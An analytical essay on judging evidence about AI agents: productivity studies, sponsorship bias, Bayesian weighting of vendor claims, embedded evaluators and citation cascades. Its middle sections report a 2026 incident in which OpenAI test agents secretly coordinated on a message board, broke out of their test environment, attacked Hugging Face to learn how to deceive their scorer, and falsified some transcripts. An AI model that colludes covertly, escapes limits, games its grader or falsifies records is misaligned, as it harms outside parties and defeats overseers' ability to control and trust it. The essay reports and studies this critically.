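Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 programmers from the first lines of code to a release, a packaged version for others to use. They combined public GitHub activity with confidential Microsoft records of who used the company's AI tools. They inferred the use of other tools from traces in public projects. For example, they counted a programmer's first change to a CLAUDE.md instruction file as the start of Claude Code use.

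The researchers matched each new user with a similar programmer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appeared not to use AI in the same year could have been using it privately. The table shows the estimated changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a programmer | Agents working on their own |
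|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

The study's headline increase of about 180% is the sum of the three effects on commits. The effects on releases add up to 30%, a total that excludes agents working on their own because they cannot issue releases. Excluding those agents from the commit total too lowers it to about 145%, still nearly five times the increase in releases.

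The two figures also cover different people. Demirer and colleagues measured each change against a programmer's earlier average, so they had to exclude anyone with no releases in the weeks before adoption. For Claude Code, 2,800 of the 17,346 programmers in the analysis of commits remained. The 30% therefore excludes any first releases that AI helped people issue.

Programmers also tend to adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. To estimate how much this matters, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a tool without AI that packages software to run on different machines. Commits were 23% higher 21 to 30 weeks after people adopted it. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, but it suggests that the timing of adoption could explain part of the AI effect, though hardly an increase of 109%.

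Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains mainly to the human work between writing code and releasing it, such as review and testing. The company that He and colleagues studied had the same bottleneck, since pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Agents may also write longer code for the same result, which would inflate the line count but not the number of releases.

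A software release has value only if it helps someone. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase. The share with fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have had trouble finding them. Ratings also can't measure the value of software a company writes for its own staff.

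A count of activity gives every item the same weight. Suppose a programmer merges 10 pull requests in May, one of which stops card payments from failing. In June the programmer merges 20 that only tidy up old code. The count has doubled, although customers gained far more in May. Setting a target for the count makes it even less informative, because people then have a reason to raise it whether or not the extra work is useful. To judge value, a company would need other records, such as faults that reached customers, hours saved or sales.

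### Checking the results from outside

Outsiders can seldom repeat these studies. He et al. published their analysis code, so another company could run it on its own records, but they cannot share the original data. Anthropic published the instructions it gave Claude for classifying tool calls, so readers can look for badly worded questions but cannot recount the answers. The inability to repeat a study matters more when the company that holds the data has an interest in the result.

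Public data can replace some private records. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on more than 30 million GitHub commits by 170,000 programmers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. This method doesn't need developers' cooperation, but it covers only public code, and the classifier sometimes mislabels functions.

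Other companies also hold some records of the same agents. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports a median Claude Code session of one minute, with one session in 1,000 lasting more than 94 minutes. A session can contain several turns, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, but both sets show mostly short runs and a few very long ones. The University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas* publishes its exact method for calculating turn length from coding agents' traces, so others could measure their own agents the same way.

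These alternatives work best for coding agents, which leave traces on programmers' computers and in public projects. Outsiders have no comparable way to check how often people oversee the other agents that use Anthropic's API.

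## When the developer studies its own agents

Ranking peer-reviewed papers above blog posts works best when practitioners see only their own cases and researchers can run controlled comparisons. An AI developer is both practitioner and researcher. It trains the model, runs agents on it for customers and its own staff, and keeps the logs. It also employs researchers and can afford thousands of test runs. A study on its blog may be better than any an outsider could carry out, so it would make little sense to rank it below a paper just because of where it was published.

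OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test in July 2026. When OpenAI reviewed the records of an earlier training run, it found that serious cases of agents communicating with one another without permission had become more common as the run went on, a trend that could not have been found by testing a finished model.

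Until recently, outside evaluators often had access only to the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo evaluates models and would benefit from more access, but OpenAI's account supports the argument, since the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

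The same position gives a developer more ways to mislead. The developer chooses what to measure and which results to release, it sells the product, and outsiders usually cannot repeat the work. For example, Anthropic concluded from its logs that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a finding that suited its commercial interests.

Many practitioners are still separate from developers. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed ran their agents on ready-made models, and academic researchers seldom see any company's logs. The old division between people who have cases and people who can run controlled studies still largely holds for these practitioners and researchers.

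### What sponsorship did to drug trials

Drug companies also test the products they sell, and medical researchers have measured how this affects the results. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined evidence from 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

| Outcome | How often in sponsored studies, relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
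|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 times | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 times | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 times | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50% of unsponsored studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Most of the studies behind these figures appeared in peer-reviewed journals, so peer review did not remove the difference.

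Ordinary design flaws do not explain it either. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, concealed the next patient's group, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were more often properly blinded, so people did not know who was getting the treatment. A reviewer who checked for these flaws under GRADE might therefore find no reason to lower a sponsored trial's rating.

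A sponsor can influence a study in ways that such checks miss. These include the framing of the question and the "spin" in the conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). GlaxoSmithKline's RECORD trial, for example, used a main outcome that included many events its drug could not have affected. An AI developer could similarly report only correct numbers and still favor its own agent, by comparing it with a rival's older model or choosing a benchmark that suits it.

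The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called it "definitive evidence" of bias, but the review rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for favourable results and low for favourable conclusions.

Part of the 27% may come from how companies choose which drugs to test. A company may know its drug well and pay for a trial only when the drug is likely to succeed, which could make favourable results more common without any bias. But that would not explain why sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their own results, so some bias seems likely.

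How much less a sponsored trial should count depends on whether the extra favourable results come from drugs that work, and the 27% alone doesn't show that. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent trials favour 70% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. A favourable result is then about 2.3 times as likely for a drug that works as for one that doesn't. If sponsored trials favour both groups 1.27 times as often, the percentages become 89% and 38%, and the ratio is still 2.3. But if all the extra favourable results come from drugs that don't work, the percentages are 70% and 57%, and the ratio falls to 1.2.

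The size of the effect may also differ for AI. Regulators require drug companies to run trials before they can sell a drug, and often influence what the trials measure. AI developers mostly choose their own tests, which leaves more room for bias. But a customer can try an agent on last month's work and find out within days that it fails, whereas a single doctor could not have seen that the heart drugs in CAST were killing patients.

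### How much to discount praise

Suppose a vendor says "it works" 90% of the time when its product works and 70% of the time when it doesn't. Otherwise, it says the product failed. These figures are invented, but they show how a vendor's interest in success can make its claims of success weaker evidence than its reports of failure.

Praise appears in 90% of the cases in which the product works and 70% of those in which it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. A reader who started at 50% should now think there is a 56% chance that the product works. An admission of failure appears in 10% of the cases in which the product works and 30% of those in which it doesn't, so it is three times as likely when the product doesn't work. It should lower the reader's confidence from 50% to 25%.

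A vendor's admission of a fault in its own agent is stronger evidence than a favorable claim about it, because the vendor is less likely to make a false admission than a false favorable claim. This is true even though the vendor can be equally honest in both statements.

Some statements that look like admissions also help the company. After the attack, OpenAI wrote that, without adequate safeguards, its models were "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to find and exploit security weaknesses across several computer systems. This admits a danger, but customers and investors can also read it as evidence that the models are very capable. Such a statement should count for less than an admission that only embarrasses the company.

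A company gives stronger evidence that it is reporting openly when it volunteers a fact nobody else knew. If a victim or a journalist is about to reveal the fact, the company loses little by admitting it first.

### Who reported the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. Instead, some of them found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

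| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage that agents had caused, and testing later resumes |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has broken in |
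| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed postmortem |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Hugging Face, the victim, reported the attack first, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but did not name the system's owner. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. By the time OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility, Hugging Face was already investigating and might well have traced the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI's admission is very strong evidence that its agents carried out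 the attack, but only moderate evidence that OpenAI reports such incidents without outside pressure.

The August report includes admissions that OpenAI could have left out. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering what one of its teams had noticed in May. OpenAI had little reason to invent this failure, so readers can be fairly sure it happened.

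OpenAI's explanation for the failure deserves less weight. The company says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. That may be true, but it also makes the decision to resume testing look like a mistake rather than a risk that managers knowingly took. One paragraph of a report can therefore contain both an admission against the developer's interest and a self-serving claim.

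Hugging Face had its own records of events on its servers and no reason to protect OpenAI, so readers do not have to rely on OpenAI's account of those events. Forlini notes that Hugging Face's postmortem was also more technical than OpenAI's report and included evidence from Hugging Face's systems. However, nearly all the evidence about events inside OpenAI came from OpenAI.

### What METR found about the agents' motives

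OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read messages from the agents' board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

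About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. That is 58% of the agents on the board but only a few per cent of those in the test, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. The report can't show how many of the others would have joined if they had found the board.

In early accounts, the agents' motive was to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets, and The Decoder gave the same explanation. METR concluded instead that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive the scorer. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task without solving it, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer and would fail them for cheating.

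OpenAI's account, published the same day, describes much the same events with a different emphasis. It calls the search for solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. It also says that many agents had found the correct answer days earlier but continued the attack because of the scorer.

Both explanations can be partly right. OpenAI describes an agent that reached another company's service on 9 July while searching for solutions, before the attack on Hugging Face began. METR analysed the reasons agents gave for joining that attack. Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, says in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that learning about the scorer was the most common reason, while some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks. So the search for answers probably helped lead the agents to outside systems, and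 the attempt to deceive the scorer kept most of them there.

Both reports also say that the agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents had obtained their answers, so they gained nothing from the attack. METR presents this only as its understanding and presumably learned it from OpenAI, so its report adds little to OpenAI's on this point.

OpenAI probably did not pressure METR into its conclusion, since an attempt to deceive the scorer, which included trying to falsify records, is at least as embarrassing for OpenAI as a theft of answers. But there are other reasons for caution. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that METR was slow to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the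 agent they were studying. One failed to make clear that a deceptive act was malicious. A second suggested that the first had exaggerated, on the grounds that other agents on the board had approved the act.

METR found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. It also estimated that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were obvious tests, and METR saw no sign that they had changed the overall picture. Even an accurate transcript is limited evidence, because an agent's written reasoning may omit some of what influenced its behaviour.

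### What outsiders could not check

OpenAI limited METR to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together between 26 June and 13 July. Greenblatt lists what this left out, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check it.

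The agents' activity began before this period and continued after it. OpenAI dates the first note on an improvised message board to 12 May, and says the agents attacked the company's own network again from 13 to 19 July. Readers have to take OpenAI's word for what happened then, and for its statement that the events did not affect its customers' data. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped it validate its findings. This makes a major error less likely, but readers have no independent CrowdStrike account to compare with OpenAI's.

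OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. A private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also withheld some details of how the main model had been trained and used. METR states at the start of the report that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. That statement is useful because readers could not have judged for themselves how much the missing material mattered.

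Forlini points out that OpenAI's report does not include the instructions it gave the agents. METR found that these instructions told the agents to use only the intended method and warned that any other would fail, so the agents were not simply following a badly worded request. METR did not investigate whether the agents' earlier training had taught them to accept requests from other agents.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

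In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

Outsiders have no records comparable to the developer's, and the result matters well beyond Anthropic. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly. The report had raised concerns about how close companies were to having AI systems that build more powerful ones on their own.

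It is hard to say which figure Anthropic would have preferred, so the calculation for a vendor's praise does not apply directly. A high figure advertises Claude's abilities and supports the argument for pacing AI development that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in the same month, but it may also encourage regulators to intervene.

A more specific concern is that Claude, as the rater, might give itself credit for work that a person led. If it did so for 10% of such work and made no other mistakes, a true share of 18% would appear as about 26%. But the same error would have produced a figure of at least 10% in February, when Anthropic reported less than 1%. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a constant bias of this size cannot explain the rise.

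An error that grew over time could explain some of the apparent increase in Claude's role. If Claude writes more of the code and notes each month, the records will show more of its work, while decisions that people make in conversation may not be recorded. A rating model might then rate Claude as leading a project that a person was still directing. To test for this, Anthropic could ask the people who worked on a random sample of tasks to rate them without seeing the model's ratings. An outside evaluator with access to the records and the staff could run the same check.

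### Who decides what outsiders can publish

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators much more access. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

An evaluator that sees more confidential information may face tighter limits on what it can publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier study of developers' internal models, the companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could disclose it. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.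 A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more flexible.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some details should stay secret because they could help malicious people or are commercially sensitive. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly.

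OpenAI's programme followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a different task. One of them, the research organisation Transluce, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares the terms of four of the arrangements at the two companies.

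| Evaluator and developer | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data or model architecture | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions that it can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on biological and chemical weapons in a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
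| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, with a team of six for four months | Two reports, subject to redactions; restrictions on what employees say |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, although its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The restriction on employees' remarks matters because employees often know things that aren't in the records. Apollo can publish something an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement.

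In an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments had no established standards yet, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right on the published terms, since few employees need permission to discuss their work with a colleague.

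Payment can also weaken an evaluator's independence. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation, and that the two already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but its criticism of Anthropic deserves more weight than its praise.

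The effect of a publication limit depends on whether the company can block a report or change it. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious problem in 80% of unsafe systems and mistakenly reports one in 10% of safe ones. If it publishes everything, 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones receive a clean report, so a safe system is 4.5 times as likely to receive one as an unsafe system.

If the company blocks half of the unfavourable reports, the clean reports are as informative as before, because the company has not changed them. A missing report is a warning, since it occurs for 40% of unsafe systems and only 5% of safe ones, but readers can notice the absence only if they knew to expect a report. If the company instead persuades the evaluator to turn half of the unfavourable reports into clean ones, a clean report appears for 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones, and the ratio of these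 rates falls to about 1.6.

Announcing an assessment before it starts protects readers against blocked reports. Apollo has said publicly that it will publish two reports, so people will notice if either fails to appear. Protecting readers against altered reports requires something else, such as METR's right to dispute redactions in public.

### Questions to ask instead of where it appeared

Who had access is usually the easiest question to answer, but the details of that access can change what a study shows. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR could use these to study how the attack worked, but not to estimate how many agents on the message board took part, because the search favoured those that had. METR described these limits in a report to OpenAI, which then provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the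 board. Readers could not tell which set METR had from a summary that said only that it "had access to the transcripts".

A finding also needs a comparison. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. This is informative because such tasks made up only 22% of the test. OpenAI's claim that the agents using the most reasoning effort drove the incident is harder to interpret. Agents with impossible tasks may have used more effort because they could not finish, so the effect of effort is mixed up with the effect of the task. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving agents the same tasks with different limits on reasoning.

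Outsiders also have a stake in what they report. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. California has the opposite incentive, because its attorney general has to persuade a court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That number is an accusation for now. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, which none of the embedded evaluators can do.

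Finally, someone must have been able to find an error. METR at first thought that a word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of one of their projects. It learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that the word was an agent's name. If METR had written a paper after the first visit, the mistake would probably have survived peer review, because the reviewers would not have had the transcripts.

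## How much agreement between sources should count

Suppose a paper, a blog post and a news article all report that an agent design works. How much their agreement should raise a reader's confidence depends on whether the three writers could have been wrong independently of each other. If two of them took the claim from the third, the three reports should count as one piece of evidence.

### Three reports of the same claim

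Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and three sources then report it. Each source would have an 80% chance of reporting the claim if it were true and a 40% chance if it were false, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 2.

The sources are independent if, given the truth of the matter, one source's error makes another's no more likely. The probability that all three report a true claim is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. For a false claim it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. Dividing the first number by the second gives 8, which is also 2 × 2 × 2. For independent sources, therefore, likelihood ratios multiply:

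*odds after the reports = odds before × ratio of source 1 × ratio of source 2 × ratio of source 3*

The reader's odds of 30 to 70 become 240 to 70, or about 77%.

If two of the sources just repeat the third, all three will report a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.4. Their agreement then has a combined likelihood ratio of only 2, which raises the probability that the claim is true to only 46%.

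Readers often don't know whether the two sources copied the claim or reached it independently. If both are equally likely, the probability that all the sources make the claim is the average of its values in the two cases: (0.8 + 0.512) / 2 = 0.656 for a true claim and (0.4 + 0.064) / 2 = 0.232 for a false one.

| Relation between the sources | All three report it if true | All three report it if false | Combined ratio | Reader's confidence |
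|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.512 | 0.064 | 8 | 77% |
| Two repeat the other | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 46% |
| Even chance of either | 0.656 | 0.232 | 2.8 | 55% |

The 55% is closer to 46% than to 77% because agreement is evidence of copying. Copies always agree, but independent sources often don't, so seeing all three agree raises the chance that two are copies from 50% to about 72%.

Further agreement can reduce confidence. If ten such sources all report the claim, and there is an even chance that nine of them repeat the tenth, the combined ratio is about 2.3 and the reader's confidence in the claim is 49%, lower than with three sources. Ten independent sources of this quality would all report a true claim only about 11% of the time, so a reader who finds all ten agreeing has reason to look for a common origin.

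### How sources come to share a mistake

Copying is the simplest way for sources to lose their independence. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which tests leading models on realistic tasks, cites three percentages from the study of production agents by Pan and colleagues. The citation is ordinary, but the matching percentages in the two papers still come from only one survey. The later paper also repeats the earlier one's flawed claim that 68% of agents stop for a human within ten steps, although the "user" in the survey question could also be software. The later paper's own tests are separate evidence about what models can do, but not about how many steps deployed agents run.

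Researchers who have never read each other's work can still share material, such as a model, a benchmark or a vendor's data. SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified are both drawn from the same larger set of problems. If a model learned the published answers in training, a laboratory testing it on Lite and another testing it on Verified could both overrate it, and their agreement would seem to confirm the result. OpenAI and METR wrote separate reports on the Hugging Face attack, but both relied on OpenAI's records for what happened inside the company.

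Selection can mislead several studies in the same way even when they share no data. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) interviewed people at 12 companies about their use of AI in production. Seven companies used assistants for work such as writing and debugging code. Four gave agents bounded tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing logs, and only one had gone further. The study concludes that because capable agents were already available, the important difference was whether companies could adequately limit what information an agent could access and what it could output.

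Pan and colleagues also found that most production agents worked within narrow limits. The two teams appear to have collected their data separately, so their agreement is useful evidence about how deployed agents work. It is much weaker evidence that these limits make deployments succeed, because both studies focused on practices that had reached production. More studies with the same design would have the same problem.

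### How "95% of deployments fail" spread

One of the most repeated statistics about business AI comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025). They wrote it for NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops infrastructure for networks of agents. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

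The figure comes from a chart about AI tools built for a particular task rather than general chatbots. In the chart, 60% of organisations had investigated such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had "successfully implemented" one. The other 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded.

Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, makes this correction and notes that 5% of 52 interviews would be only two or three organisations. If it was three, and the 52 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 16%. The corrected success rate is even less certain. Three successes among ten organisations that ran pilots would give a range of about 7% to 65%.

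Challapally and colleagues also define success in more than one way. In a note below the chart, success means that users or executives have remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance targets, and the researchers report measuring returns six months after the pilot. The summary describes the 5% only as having reached production. A tool that staff used every day for a modest benefit might succeed by one definition and fail by another. The researchers call the figures "directionally accurate" and warn that six months may be too short to judge complex systems.

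Estrada's Fortune article *MIT report* (2025) brought the number to a wide audience on 18 August, under a headline saying that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. The article gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees. A day later, Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide* (2025) gave the correct figures of 52 interviews and 153 survey responses.

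The wrong numbers make copying easier to trace. Another website's article, also titled *MIT report*, has the same 150 interviews and 350 employees. Two writers who had each read the original would be unlikely to make the same two mistakes, so the other website probably relied on Fortune or Fortune's source. Scholars of old manuscripts use shared errors in the same way to work out which scribe copied from which.

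Few readers could check the claim at first. According to Wiblin, the report was not public when the Fortune story spread, and the link led to a form for requesting a copy. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, demanding that NANDA release its full data or retract the report.

The researchers also stood to gain from the result. They argue that business AI fails because most tools don't learn or remember, recommend agents as the remedy, and name NANDA's own technology as part of the solution. Wiblin reports that all four were developing or selling agent technology. The only reviewer named in the report, Pradyumna Chari, is also one of its authors. But Wiblin goes too far when he concludes that a quarter of projects could "easily turn a profit", since a project could count as a success for raising productivity alone.

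*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a preprint about making agents more reliable, repeats the 95% figure and also credits the NANDA report with a finding that 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI initiatives. The report does not contain that number. A follow-up article in Fortune (2025) attributes a 42% figure to S&P Global, but describes it as the share of generative AI pilots that companies abandoned. At least one of these two sources has probably changed what the number measures.

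In the first version of their study, Pan and colleagues applied the claim to agents, writing that 95% of agent deployments fail. They cited NANDA's project website for this, although their reference list also included the report itself. In that report, Challapally and colleagues mainly described tools that were not agents, and they recommended agents as the solution.

| Source | What the figure describes |
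|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues, chart | 5% of organisations successfully implemented a task-specific tool |
| Challapally and colleagues, summary | 95% of organisations get no return |
| Challapally and colleagues, same paragraph | 5% of integrated AI pilots extract millions in value |
| Estrada | 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing |
| *The Six Sigma Agent* | 95% of enterprise generative AI implementations fail to meet production expectations |
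| Pan and colleagues, first version | 95% of agent deployments fail |

The figure had already changed from organisations to pilots within the original report, so journalists were not the only ones at fault.

The version of the paper in ICML's proceedings no longer includes the 95%. Pan and colleagues now write that agent deployments "often fail or underdeliver" and cite three other sources. One tests agents that use websites, one is a news report on the research firm Gartner's forecast that companies will scrap over 40% of agent projects by 2027, and one compares the marketing of agents with users' experience. None measures how many deployments have failed, but the new wording needs less support. The paper still cites the study by Challapally and colleagues, but only for examining economic viability from executives' point of view.

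The two news articles, the preprint and the first version of Pan and colleagues' paper all trace back to one survey, which provides almost no evidence about how often agents fail. A reader who treated them as four independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would wrongly raise their confidence from 30% to 87%.

### Citations without new data

Something similar can happen in peer-reviewed research. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the belief that beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also injures the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis. He mapped citations among all the English-language papers on the subject in PubMed, a database of medical research.

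Good Authority's *Bias in citation networks* quotes results for a network of 242 papers and 675 citations, which formed 220,553 citation paths supporting one belief. A citation path is a chain of citations from one paper back to an earlier one. Paths multiply quickly. If five review articles cite one experiment, and ten later papers each cite all five reviews, there are 50 paths from the later papers back to that one experiment.

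Greenberg identified several ways citations gave the belief more authority than it deserved. Authors neglected papers that weakened it, which he calls citation bias. Papers without data on the question spread it further, which he calls amplification. He uses "invention" for practices such as turning a hypothesis into a fact just by citing it. The 95% figure was amplified too, and changing its subject from AI tools to agents seems close to invention.

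Papers with data may not be independent evidence either. The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, notes that four of the most authoritative papers in Greenberg's network came from the same laboratory, and that two of these used the same data without citing each other. The blog is itself a small example of the problem, because it wrongly says the belief is about the muscles of Alzheimer's patients.

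*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in research on surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Fifty-one follow-up studies cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation worked received only two citations. *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications”* reports that researchers tried to trace a frequently repeated claim about suicide among doctors and could not identify a single primary source. Every chain of citations ended in a paper that gave no further citation, did not contain the claim or was inaccessible.

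Citation errors add to the problem. *MyCites* reports a study of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the claim at all. If each citation had that chance of being wrong, a claim that passed through five citations would have a 31% chance of at least one unsupported step. Counting the datasets behind a claim is therefore safer than counting the papers that repeat it.

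### Does varied evidence confirm more?

Many philosophers of science accept the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of one kind, other things being equal. If a thermometer shows that a room is warm, a reading from a second thermometer should be more persuasive than another reading from the first.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that this can fail. In their model, a source is either reliable or a randomiser, and the person using it doesn't know which. A reliable source always reports the truth, while a randomiser answers "yes" with a fixed probability, whatever the truth is.

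Suppose a source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a randomiser answers "yes" 20% of the time. In a simple version of the model, in which each source reports directly on the hypothesis, the calculation is:

| Evidence | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "yes" | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 2.25 |
| "Yes" from two separate sources | 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.1296 | 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256 | 5.1 |
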